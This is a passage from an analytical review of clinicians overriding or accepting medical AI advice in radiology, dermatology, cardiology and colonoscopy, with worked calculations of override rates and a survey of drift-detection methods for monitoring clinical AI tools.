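The average hid gains and losses. The AI helped when it was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. It also helped on cases where the radiologists were unsure and did harm where they were sure. The radiologists seem to have misjudged when to rely on the tool, rather than simply ignoring it. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that for most cases the best decision came from the radiologist alone or the AI alone.

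The clot tool from the earlier example shows how to work out the right weight to give a flag. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the tool is 18 times as likely to flag a scan with a clot as a scan without one (0.90 / 0.05). Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a clot at 30% before seeing the flag. Those are odds of 0.43 to 1, and multiplying by 18 gives 7.7 to 1, or a chance of about 89%. A radiologist who moves only to 50% has given the flag too little weight. The calculation assumes that the tool and the radiologist aren't misled by the same things. If both tend to mistake a blurred vessel for a clot, the flag adds less information.

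### Two rates that separate good overrides from bad ones

Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are both failures of override, and a hospital that counts only how often its clinicians override the tool can't detect either. It would need two other rates:

wrong-advice rejection rate = wrong AI outputs that clinicians override / all wrong AI outputs

right-advice acceptance rate = right AI outputs that clinicians accept / all right AI outputs

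Over-acceptance lowers the first rate and under-use lowers the second. If e is the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, R the rejection rate and A the acceptance rate, then

override rate = e × R + (1 − e) × (1 − A).

Very different values of e, R and A can produce the same override rate. Suppose radiologists at each of three hospitals read 10,000 scans and override the tool on 500.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
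|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong AI outputs | 500 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Right outputs overridden | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong-advice rejection rate | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Right-advice acceptance rate | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Wrong final diagnoses | 0 | 500 | 400 |

Hospital B has a poor tool, and its radiologists accept half of the tool's wrong outputs. Hospital C has an excellent tool, but its radiologists make four times as many errors as they would if they accepted every output. They accept 96% of the correct outputs, but there are so many correct outputs that rejecting the other 4% causes many errors.

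The same holds for the original 10,000 scans, where the tool was right 9,425 times and wrong 575 times. A fall of one percentage point in the acceptance rate adds 94 errors, and a fall of one point in the rejection rate adds about six. A campaign to make radiologists more suspicious of this tool would therefore increase the number of errors unless it raised the rejection rate by more than 16 points for every point it took off the acceptance rate. (A missed clot may do more harm than a false alarm, so a hospital would want to calculate both rates separately for flagged and unflagged scans.)

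Experimenters can calculate these rates because they know the correct diagnosis for every case. A hospital has to estimate them by having experts reread scans on which the clinician and the AI agreed or disagreed, as described earlier.

### Do explanations help?

Explanations are a common proposal for raising both rates, because a clinician who sees why the tool reached its answer should be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Two studies from 2026 seem to support this for doctors, though both results are weaker than they first look.

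Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz. Each case had a short text and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their own diagnosis. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's own errors in the output.

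Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) and the list by 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0), but neither gain was distinguishable from zero. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists notice when GPT-4 was wrong. They also counted how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's, and the two rates are calculated from those counts. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation was correct.

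| Format | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single diagnosis | 69–75% | 81–90% |
| Ranked list of five | 20–37% | 75–88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 70% | 91–94% |

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as radiologists who saw almost no explanation. They did better than that group because they accepted right advice more often and because the advice itself was slightly more accurate. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, or one more case in 20. Among cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the format mattered most. That is a fair objection, but there is still little evidence here that explanations help radiologists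 catch errors.

The list did much worse. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, though in three of those the right one was further down the list. Radiologists still gave the list's wrong first diagnosis most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so readers stop looking for others. Some of the radiologists' wrong answers would have matched GPT-4's anyway, since a radiologist working alone can make the same mistake.

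The other study, on skin disease, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In the preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. The public had to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs, and the AI was always right on ten and wrong on the other two. Participants saw the AI's answer either alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

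| What the public saw | Change in accuracy when AI was right | Change in accuracy when AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. They made people follow the AI more without making them better at judging it. In one example, the AI called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, and the explanation was that one half didn't match the other. A layperson can see that this is roughly true but has no way of knowing that it doesn't prove the mole is a melanoma.

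The physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph, from a wide range of skin conditions. Wrong AI advice hardly changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it, and Xu and colleagues call the physicians resilient.

But these physicians had little accuracy to lose, since their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. A doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis has accepted bad advice, but the accuracy figure doesn't change. The physicians also left much of the good advice unused. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, while the AI was right on about 80% of the cases. Even if all their correct first diagnoses had come from following the AI, they would have put its right answer first only about two times in five. More of them listed it second or third, since the share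 with a correct answer among their three diagnoses rose from 16% to about 60%. Some of their apparent resistance to wrong advice may therefore be reluctance to follow any advice.

Written explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, but didn't make them more accurate than seeing the AI's answer alone did. Accuracy rose 17.7 points with a written explanation and 25.8 points without any, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result in a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain MRIs. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a map of the image regions behind the prediction raised it only to 88.5%.

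The results differ partly because the studies used different kinds of explanation. In the skin study, an image model made the diagnosis and a language model then wrote a justification for it, whether or not the diagnosis was correct. In the radiology study, GPT-4 produced the reasoning and the diagnosis together, so changing the format also changed the advice. The readers also differed. An explanation helps someone who can check it against the image, and radiologists with an average of 13.6 years in medicine can check more of it than a member of the public.

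A broader review of 45 studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), also found inconsistent results. Explanations can increase trust in AI, including trust in its wrong recommendations. Experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, but the studies disagreed about this. Jackson and colleagues want researchers to aim for "appropriate trust", which means relying on advice only when it deserves it and is roughly what the two override rates measure.

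### Who answers first

The previous section suggested, for monitoring, that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This might also protect them from bad advice.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the order matters by having some participants answer before seeing the AI's advice, while others saw it from the start. Both groups then gave a second answer. The order made no clear difference to the overall accuracy of the second answers, but it did affect how people used the advice. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who got cases right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the advice first. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians answer before seeing the advice.

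Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research on diagnostic support, in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors received them before forming a hypothesis but did little afterwards. The two findings could both be true, because a doctor who has already committed to an answer is harder to mislead and also harder to help. The better order therefore depends on how often the tool is right and how accurate the doctor is without it. The doctors who most need help may be the easiest to mislead, since the physicians who deferred to the AI in the skin study had been less accurate on their own.

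### The price of disagreeing

No participant in these experiments faced a lawsuit for overriding the tool. Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI tool had flagged the abnormality than if the tool had missed it too.

This fits the imbalance in Toro-Tobon's example, where the doctor had more reason to worry about rejecting a flag than about accepting it, and it would lower the wrong-advice rejection rate for false alarms. The records a hospital keeps to monitor overrides could add to the worry, because they show which flags a radiologist rejected.

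### What vignettes leave out

The AI advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. It was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms, half of the vignettes in the chatbot trials, and 20% to 35% of the radiology cases. The clot tool in the earlier example was wrong on 5.75% of scans. Participants who see an obvious error every few cases may become warier than a working radiologist would. If so, the experiments overstate how often clinicians reject wrong advice in practice.

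The mix of cases is also unrealistic. Half of the photographs shown to the public were of melanoma, and the radiology cases came from a quiz. People who know that every case was chosen for a reason look more carefully than people who have already read dozens of normal scans that day.

Time probably matters more. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each vignette, and the radiologists in the GPT-4 study had no time limit. According to AuntMinnieEurope, an editorial accompanying the respiratory failure study warned that the usual time pressure on clinicians would probably make errors from automation bias worse. On the other hand, a doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, look up an old scan or ask a colleague, while the participants in the skin study had only a photograph.

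Few participants had time to get to know the tool. Dratsch's readers, for example, had ten mammograms in which to learn to trust it. In contrast, a radiologist who has used the same clot detector for three years may have stopped checking its negative results, or may know that it flags every scan with a breathing artifact.

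## How often clinicians override AI in routine care

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed radiologists for up to five years as they used an AI clot detector on real patients at their normal working pace. The records show how often the radiologists overrode the tool, how that rate changed over time, and how much it varied between radiologists. When a radiologist and the AI disagreed, the records can't establish which was right, because the only diagnosis to compare with the AI's output is the radiologist's own report.

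### 53,880 scans with two answers

The health system introduced the tool at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The three largest sites, which account for 75% of the scans, started within two weeks of each other in 2019. The study covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, but nearly half the scans predate the tool. The AI's answer is available for 53,880 scans, or 86% of those performed after the tool arrived, and 187 radiologists signed reports in that period.

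Software extracted the radiologists' diagnoses from the signed reports, and a misread report could look like an override. In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography*, the AI had flagged a clot on 17 heart scans where the extraction software found none in the report. A second look at the scans and reports showed that the radiologists had missed ten clots, the AI had raised five false alarms, and the software had overlooked two clots that the radiologists had reported. Overrides are so rare that if software misread just 1% of the lung-scan reports, nearly a third of the apparent overrides could be software mistakes.

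| Share of the 53,880 scans | Radiologist reports a clot | Radiologist reports no clot |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI flags a clot | 8.92% | 1.74% |
| AI does not flag a clot | 1.57% | 87.77% |

On average, each radiologist agreed with 84% of the AI's flags and 97% of its negative results. Counting every scan equally, the rates were 83.7% and 98.2%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than flags.

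That conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers, because a radiologist who was always right would show the same gap. At this health system's prevalence, such a radiologist would reject about a third of the example tool's flags but overrule only about 1% of its negative results. The real radiologists overrode the tool almost equally often in each direction, rejecting about 940 flags and adding about 850 clots. The percentages differ mainly because the AI returns far more negative results than flags.

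Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, found that radiologists at another American health system rejected 7.7% of AI flags on 30,678 scans between 2023 and 2025, about half the rate in the other study. Part of the difference is probably because the researchers excluded 9,812 scans, 24% of the total, whose reports were indeterminate or described poor image quality. Radiologists and AI are especially likely to disagree on such scans.

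In their data, the tool missed fewer than 1% of the clots radiologists reported at the main division of the lung artery, but 27% of those in the subsegmental arteries and 35% of those that were not recent. Radiologists therefore override negative results most often for small or old clots, which they also find hard to judge.

Measured against the radiologists' reports, the tool's specificity was 99.1%, compared with 94% in the manufacturer's test for FDA. The false alarms that radiologists accepted inflate the 99.1% figure, because they count as correct flags. Mansuri and colleagues argue that showing radiologists the AI's output can't have inflated it, but their argument covers only the flags that radiologists rejected, which still count as false alarms.

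### Why rejections fell from 30% to 12%

Radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study rejected nearly 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have learned that the flags were reliable, or may have developed automation bias. The tool may also have improved.

Each explanation could produce the same fall. In an invented example, the AI raises 1,000 flags in both the first year and a later year, and radiologists reject 300 in the first year and 120 in the later one.

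| | Learning | Automation bias | Better tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False alarms, first year | 120 | 300 | 300 |
| False alarms, later year | 120 | 300 | 120 |
| Real clots rejected, first year | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms accepted, later year | 0 | 180 | 0 |

The rejection rate is the same whether radiologists have learned to stop rejecting real clots or automation bias has led them to start treating patients who have no clot. Experts could distinguish the two by rereading 100 scans without seeing the AI's output or the original report. Among 50 flags rejected in the first year, they would find about 30 real clots if radiologists had learned and none otherwise. Among 50 flags accepted in the later year, they would find about ten false alarms if automation bias was the cause and none otherwise. A real hospital would probably find a mixture and need a larger sample, but the work would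 still be modest for a health system of this size.

Without such a review, the published figures allow some weaker tests.

One test is the share of scans on which radiologists report a clot. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans over the whole period. If it flagged that share every year, and radiologists began to accept an extra 18% of the flags, the share of scans with a reported clot should have risen by about 1.9 percentage points. It was 10.1% before the tool arrived and 10.3% afterwards, and the monthly figures show no clear change. These results fit better with the tool raising fewer false alarms than with radiologists changing their minds. The test isn't conclusive, because monthly rates varied between 7% and 14% and an influx of lower-risk patients could have hidden a rise. The average diagnosis rate per radiologist did rise, from 10.5% to 12.1%, but that average gives equal weight to a radiologist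 who read seven scans and one who read a thousand. The share of scans that the AI flagged each year would help settle the question, and it is already in the vendor's records.

Radiologists also reported clots on 2% to 3% of unflagged scans every year. This rate should have fallen if they had come to rely more on the tool's negative results, so the steady rate is some evidence against growing deference. However, they could have relied on negative results from the start.

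Changes in the patients explain little of the fall in the rejection rate. Emergency scans became more common, but radiologists rejected flags on them almost as often as on other scans (15.9% versus 17.2%), so this shift had little effect. The rate also fell among emergency scans alone. If the tool had not changed and radiologists were always right, the share of scans with a clot would have had to rise from about 10% to 26% to explain the fall.

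The interface is a more plausible cause. During the study, the vendor integrated the tool more closely with the reading queue and the image viewer. Some early "rejections" may have been flags that radiologists never noticed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe the tool's core functions as consistent, but the algorithm could still have been updated.

How the researchers calculated the yearly rates may also have contributed. They counted years from the first installation in 2019 and gave each site equal weight, so a site with 2,600 scans counted as much as one with 47,000. The average included new sites as they adopted the tool. If radiologists at these later sites rejected fewer flags from the beginning, the average would fall even if nobody changed their behaviour.

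The learning explanation has some support from another study. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) found real clots on nearly all the scans that only the AI had called positive. If the flags rejected early in the American study were similarly accurate, accepting more of them was an improvement. But the Dutch radiologists had not seen the AI's output, so they had overlooked these clots rather than considered and rejected the AI's flags.

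Learning also requires feedback, and a radiologist who rejects a flag rarely finds out whether the patient had a clot. Radiologists might instead learn to recognise the tool's typical false alarms, but that would give them reason to reject those alarms more confidently.

The staggered rollout offers a better test. If radiologists learn from experience, new users should reject about 30% of flags at first, whatever year they start. If an update improved the tool, rejections should fall at every site on the same date, among both new and experienced users. The analysis would have to follow individual radiologists, because many worked at more than one site and those reading scans in later years were not necessarily there at the start.

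The mortality data don't show which of these explanations is right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, a difference of more than five standard errors. The period with AI included the COVID-19 pandemic, and most of the patients had no clot, so the rise is weak evidence about the tool's effect.

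### Differences between radiologists

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, even in the fifth year, while the median radiologist rejected none. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues see the difference as persistent variation in how people work with AI, though much of it could be due to chance.

Chance alone could produce the spread in rejection rates seen in the study's fifth year, when the median was 0% and the 95th percentile was 50%. If every radiologist rejected 12% of flags on average and saw only four in a year, about 60% of them would reject none that year and about 7% would reject at least half, giving the same median and 95th percentile. Four flags is a realistic number for many of them. The 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read only 300 between them, which would have produced about 32 flags in total. The busiest 42 read 77% of all scans and saw about 105 flags each,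 so differences in their rejection rates would be less likely to be due to chance.

Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of the AI's flags and male radiologists 18.0%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037). The researchers also compared radiologists by experience, scan volume and engagement, and with that many comparisons, one result of this strength could easily be due to chance. Experience and scan volume made no clear difference.

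To examine engagement, the researchers divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they moved the pointer over the AI's key image.

| Average share of alerts inspected | Agreement with AI flags |
|---:|---:|
| 8.3% | 80.9% |
| 17.8% | 87.7% |
| 26.3% | 90.9% |
| 44.5% | 80.8% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists in the lowest group bypass the tool and rely on their own reading, while those in the highest group examine its evidence and find reasons to reject it. If so, the two groups could have the same override rate but very different habits, and only the second would consider the AI's advice before rejecting it. But people may also inspect the image more often when a flag looks doubtful, in which case the doubt causes both the inspection and the rejection.

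The measure of engagement is also uncertain. Radiologists received an average of 702 notifications each, more than 100,000 in total, but the AI flagged only about 5,700 scans, so the count presumably includes repeated notifications or something else besides flagged lung scans. The differences between the groups are statistically significant (p = 0.029), but each group has only 38 or 39 radiologists, some of whom saw few flags. These results don't support using 26% as a target for how often radiologists should inspect alerts.

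### What a second scan can prove

To see how disagreements turned out, the researchers also looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days, but only 3.8% did. The percentages imply that only the radiologist reported a clot on the first scan for about 48 of these patients, and only the AI did for about 26.

| First scan | Both find a clot on the second scan | Only the radiologist does | Neither does |
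|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the radiologist found a clot (about 48 patients) | 15% | 31% | 54% |
| Only the AI found a clot (about 26 patients) | 31% | 4% | 65% |

The 54% is about what one would expect if every one of those overrides had been correct, because these patients would normally have received blood thinners. In *Correlation between anticoagulant initiation time and thrombolysis at 30 days after anticoagulation*, Zhou, Yang and Liu (2025) rescanned 205 patients after 30 days of treatment and found that the clots had completely disappeared in 112 (55%). The 54% therefore can't be taken as the share of cases in which the radiologist was wrong to override a negative result.

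The match is partly luck. Many of the American patients returned sooner than 30 days, when fewer clots would have dissolved, but the clots that the AI misses tend to be small and may dissolve faster. In a small imaging study, *Feasibility of monitoring the resolution of acute pulmonary embolism*, the number of clots in the segmental arteries fell by 63% after one week, and only 10% of all clots remained after a month.

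A negative second scan gives a little more information about a rejected flag, because a patient whose radiologist reported no clot would usually go untreated, and a real clot would be more likely to still be there. However, the body can dissolve small clots without treatment. Of the 26 patients in this group, eight (31%, 95% confidence interval roughly 14% to 52%) had a clot on the second scan that both the AI and the radiologist found. Some of those clots may have formed after the first scan.

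Patients who returned for a second scan are also a selected group. Of those whose first scan had a clot that only the radiologist reported, 9.4% returned, compared with 3.5% of those whose first scan was negative according to both the radiologist and the AI. Doctors probably order a second scan because the patient is still ill or because they doubt the first result, so errors are likely to be more common among returning patients.

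Mansuri and colleagues offer a similar check for clots found on scans ordered for other reasons. Doctors ordered a dedicated lung scan within 30 days for 91 patients with a reported or possible clot. The scan confirmed a clot in 42 of the 54 patients the AI had also flagged (78%) and in 19 of the 37 the AI had not flagged (51%). Radiologists may be wrong more often when they report a clot that the AI has not flagged, or those clots may be smaller and quicker to dissolve. Experts would have to reread the original images to find out.

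### Heart scans in a randomised trial

Cardiologists disagreed with their AI tool more often. In stress echocardiography, a cardiologist uses ultrasound to watch the heart before and during exercise or a drug that makes it work harder. A section of the heart wall that moves poorly under stress suggests a narrowed coronary artery. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026) analysed 854 patients from the group in the British PROTEUS trial whose clinicians received a report from the AI tool EchoGo Pro.

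| Clinician's reading | AI: high risk | AI: low risk | AI: no result | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 38 | 77 | 38 | 153 |
| Negative | 36 | 474 | 181 | 691 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 74 | 558 | 222 | 854 |

The published concordance between the AI and the clinicians is 60%, but this counts every scan without an AI result as a disagreement. Where both gave a result, they agreed on 512 of 625 scans (82%). Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because most scans were negative. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is only 0.30, and clinicians read as negative 36 of the 74 scans the AI rated high-risk.

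In some of these disagreements, both sides may be right. The clinician looked for any abnormal movement caused by stress, while the tool estimated the risk of severe disease, defined as an artery at least 70% blocked. For a patient with a moderate narrowing, the clinician could correctly report a positive result and the tool could correctly report low risk.

The tool rejected 222 scans (26%) for poor image quality. Clinicians were able to interpret 219 of these, and 38 of their 153 positive cases came from this group. Rejected scans were more common among men and people with a family history of coronary disease, and less common among people with high cholesterol, though the statistical evidence for each difference was fairly weak. Monitoring only the scans with an AI result would have left out a quarter of the patients clinicians diagnosed with disease.

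Disagreement was also more common in some groups, affecting 18% of patients overall but 22% of those with high blood pressure, 26% of those with diabetes and 28% of those with known coronary disease. Mahdavi and colleagues think this is because the tool uses only images, while clinicians also know the patient's history. That is plausible, but a clinician who knows that a patient has heart disease may also be too quick to see it on the scan. Without a reference standard such as an angiogram (an X-ray of the coronary arteries), we can't tell from the disagreements whether the history helped or misled clinicians.

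The cardiologists' reasons come from a separate survey of 61 British consultants about AI in general. If the AI contradicted them, most would order more tests, review the patient's data or ask a colleague. They said that AI lacks the patient's context, and worried about wrong treatment and their own legal liability. To disregard the AI without doing anything further, they wanted to be 69% sure of their diagnosis if they had found disease and the AI had not, and 65% sure in the reverse case. These figures do not support the idea, suggested by Toro-Tobon's thyroid example, that doctors find it harder to dismiss an AI that reports disease than one that reports none. However, the survey measured what cardiologists expect to do, and their behaviour in practice may differ.

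### Polyps, where pathology can check every answer

After a colonoscopy, a pathologist can examine each removed polyp under a microscope to check whether the AI or the endoscopist was right. *Human-Machine Interaction in Optical Polyp Diagnosis* compared accepted and rejected AI diagnoses with pathology in a group of patients from 2022 to 2025. The AI classified each polyp during the procedure as neoplastic (a growth that may become cancer) or hyperplastic (usually harmless), and the endoscopist accepted that diagnosis or gave a different one.

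This design can provide both the wrong-advice rejection rate and the right-advice acceptance rate, because pathology results are available for polyps whether or not the endoscopist and the AI agreed. Endoscopists could also choose from more categories than the AI, so they sometimes had to reject its answer to give a more specific one, a kind of override that doesn't occur with a yes-or-no clot detector.

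Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial, reported in *Comparing Endoscopist Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps Assisted by Artificial Intelligence*. In one group the AI diagnosed the polyps alone, and in the other endoscopists decided after seeing its answer. The comparison tests whether human involvement, including overrides, corrects more errors than it introduces.

*Implementation Strategies to Optimize Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Optical Polyp Diagnosis* (Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln, 2025) proposes a change that would make this kind of check harder. For polyps of up to 5 mm, the diagnosis made during the procedure would replace pathology whenever the endoscopist and the AI agreed. This could save a lot of laboratory work, but shared errors would go unnoticed unless the hospital kept sending a random sample of these polyps to the laboratory.

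### Uses for an override log

An override log works best as an early warning for a whole department. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's health system, the AI flagged an average of about 95 scans a month. If radiologists normally reject 12% of them, they reject about 11 a month, and a jump to 23 would stand out at once. The hospital could then check for a software update, a new scanner or a change in patients. A drop in rejections deserves the same attention, since it could mean that radiologists have stopped checking.

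The log is much less informative about individual radiologists. Even the busiest quarter saw only about 105 flags each over the whole period, so it could take years to tell whether a radiologist's unusual override rate was due to chance. Ranking radiologists by override rate would also give them a reason to agree with the tool.

The log can also help experts choose which scans to review. They could start with flags that radiologists rejected, because a clot missed there may still need treatment. They could then examine the clots that radiologists added, grouped by size and location, to give the manufacturer a list of what its tool misses. To estimate accuracy, they would also need the random sample of agreed scans described earlier.

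Hospitals should also keep alert and inspection records like those the vendor in the lung-clot study collected. With those records attached to each override, a hospital could separate flags that radiologists considered and rejected from flags they may never have noticed. It should review the diagnosis for the first group and change the alert to address the second.

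## Tests of drift detectors on stored and simulated data

An override log records a tool's errors only when clinicians notice them. Label-free monitoring is meant to avoid this dependence by tracking the tool's inputs, outputs or uncertainty, which doesn't require the true diagnoses. Researchers test these detectors by running them on old scans in date order, as if the patients were arriving today. Because each scan already has a diagnosis, they can check whether the detector's alarms coincide with falls in accuracy. They can also alter the scans from a chosen date, then measure how long the detector takes to react and how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Hospitals can rarely measure the delay or the false alarm rate in live use, because they don't know when the tool began to decline.

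### Two early tests on chest X-rays

In *CHEXSTRAY*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) used chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital, drawn from a public collection that preserves the order of the exams. They trained a model on X-rays from 2007 to 2012, used 2013 as the reference year, and treated 11,509 X-rays from 2014 as if they came from new patients.

Each day, their system compared the previous 30 days of X-rays with the reference year. It compared the information stored with each image (such as the patient's age and sex, the view and the exposure), the model's output scores, and a compressed numerical summary of the image. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to shrink an image and rebuild it, produced the summary. The system then combined all the comparisons into one score:

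combined score = sum of weight × (today's value − usual value) / usual variation.

With the signs set so that the score measures similarity, a lower score means that the new X-rays look less like the old ones.

Soin and colleagues compared this combined score with the model's AUROC, a common measure of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers added side views, which the model was not trained to read, AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85 and the combined score fell to about −4. When they removed the front views, AUROC was about 0.75 and the combined score about −8. Adding children's X-rays lowered the combined score more sharply than it lowered AUROC. The researchers considered this desirable because chest X-ray tools typically lack clearance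 for use in children.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced every X-ray from June 2014 onwards with cases that the model found difficult. The combined score fell along with accuracy, with or without weights on the comparisons. The weighted score clearly separated the easy and difficult cases, but with equal weights their curves lay close together. The researchers had chosen the weights by measuring which comparisons moved with accuracy in data from 2013, after adding difficult cases selected in much the same way. They had therefore tuned the detector on the kind of change they tested it on, which a hospital can't do for an unforeseen change. They also set no alarm threshold, so the study gives no detection delay or false-alarm rate.

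*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detectors on a real change with a known date, the arrival of COVID-19. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Ontario, and a model that looked for 14 findings. The main detector combined a compressed summary of each image with the model's 14 outputs, and tested whether 500 recent X-rays differed from 500 taken about two months earlier.

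The detector signalled one change after the first wave arrived and another after it ended, but Kore and colleagues don't quantify the delays. The model's average AUROC hardly changed. The researchers conclude that tracking accuracy is a poor way to detect changes in the data.

A hospital mainly wants to know whether patients are at risk. If the model was as accurate as before, the alarm correctly detected a change in the data but was unnecessary for safety. If accuracy fell in a way that the average concealed, the alarm was valuable. The study can't show which happened, partly because software extracted the "true" findings from radiologists' reports, and partly because an average over 14 findings can hide a problem with one of them. In a related experiment, average scores changed by less than 3% while the scores for individual findings changed more.

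Kore and colleagues then changed the mix of patients artificially, comparing 4,000 X-rays with another 4,000. The detector picked up a "5% increase" in patients aged 18 to 35, but only picked up an increase in patients over 65 when it reached 30%. The researchers couldn't explain the difference and worried that the detector might protect some groups less well. Part of the difference may be due to how they counted, since a 5% increase meant drawing 5% of the second set entirely from the chosen group. Young adults made up 6% of patients, so this nearly doubled their share, to about 11%. The 30% increase raised the share of over-65s from 62% to about 73%, which is a larger change in percentage points but a much smaller one in proportion.

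With 4,000 X-rays in each set, the detector needed a 40% increase in male patients to detect drift, and with 500 it missed even the largest increase tested. This hospital system contributed about 900 usable X-rays a week to the study, so collecting 4,000 would take more than a month. The detector probably detected drift with 500 X-rays during the pandemic because COVID-19 changed far more than the ratio of men to women. The researchers give no false-alarm rate for any of these tests.

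They describe a good use for a drift detector even where a hospital checks accuracy directly. Suppose a tool is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital audits 90 men and 10 women each month to match its usual patient mix. The audit will show an error rate of about 9%. If the mix changes to 10% men and 90% women but the audit sample stays the same, the audit will still show about 9%, although the real rate is now about 19%. A drift alarm would prompt the hospital to change its sample.

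### How small a decline a detector can find

*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) applied a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small deviations from normal, to a tool that looks for breast cancer in mammograms from a public dataset. The chart tracked the share of mammograms that the tool classified as negative, which can be calculated without knowing the diagnoses. After an abrupt change of 1.5 standard deviations, the chart took five days on average to raise an alarm. False alarms came about 293 days apart.

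These are good figures, but a change of 1.5 standard deviations is large. The clot tool from the earlier examples shows how large. A hospital that performs 200 scans in a five-day week has 40 a day, the volume at which Prathapan and colleagues expect almost no false alarms over 60 days. The tool flags 17.75% of scans, so the standard deviation of the daily share is

√(0.1775 × 0.8225 / 40) = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

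The share of flagged scans would have to move by nine points to match the published test, but it moved by only 1.5 points in the earlier example, when the tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%.

The hospital could tune the chart to that smaller change. The chart would then take about 50 working days to detect it at the same false-alarm rate, according to a standard approximation that gives about four days for the published case. That is still quicker than an annual audit. But a small fall in prevalence would set off the same alarm, so experts would still have to read scans to find out whether the tool's performance had declined.

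### Warnings about single scans

A hospital can also check whether the tool is likely to be wrong about an individual patient's scan. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford system, first published in 2025, that does this for software that detects bleeding in the brain. The researchers trained five models of different designs to do the same job as the main tool. Agreement ranges from zero, if none of the five agrees with the main tool, to 100%, if all do. The system shows the radiologist whether to place more, the same or less confidence in the main tool's result. Because it uses only the main tool's answers, it works with commercial products whose internal workings are secret.

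Fang and colleagues tested it on nearly 3,000 head scans. When the main tool reported a bleed, the accuracy gained from low-agreement warnings outweighed the burden of false warnings, however common bleeds were. When the tool reported no bleed, the warnings helped modestly if bleeds were common, but false warnings often outweighed the benefit if bleeds were rare.

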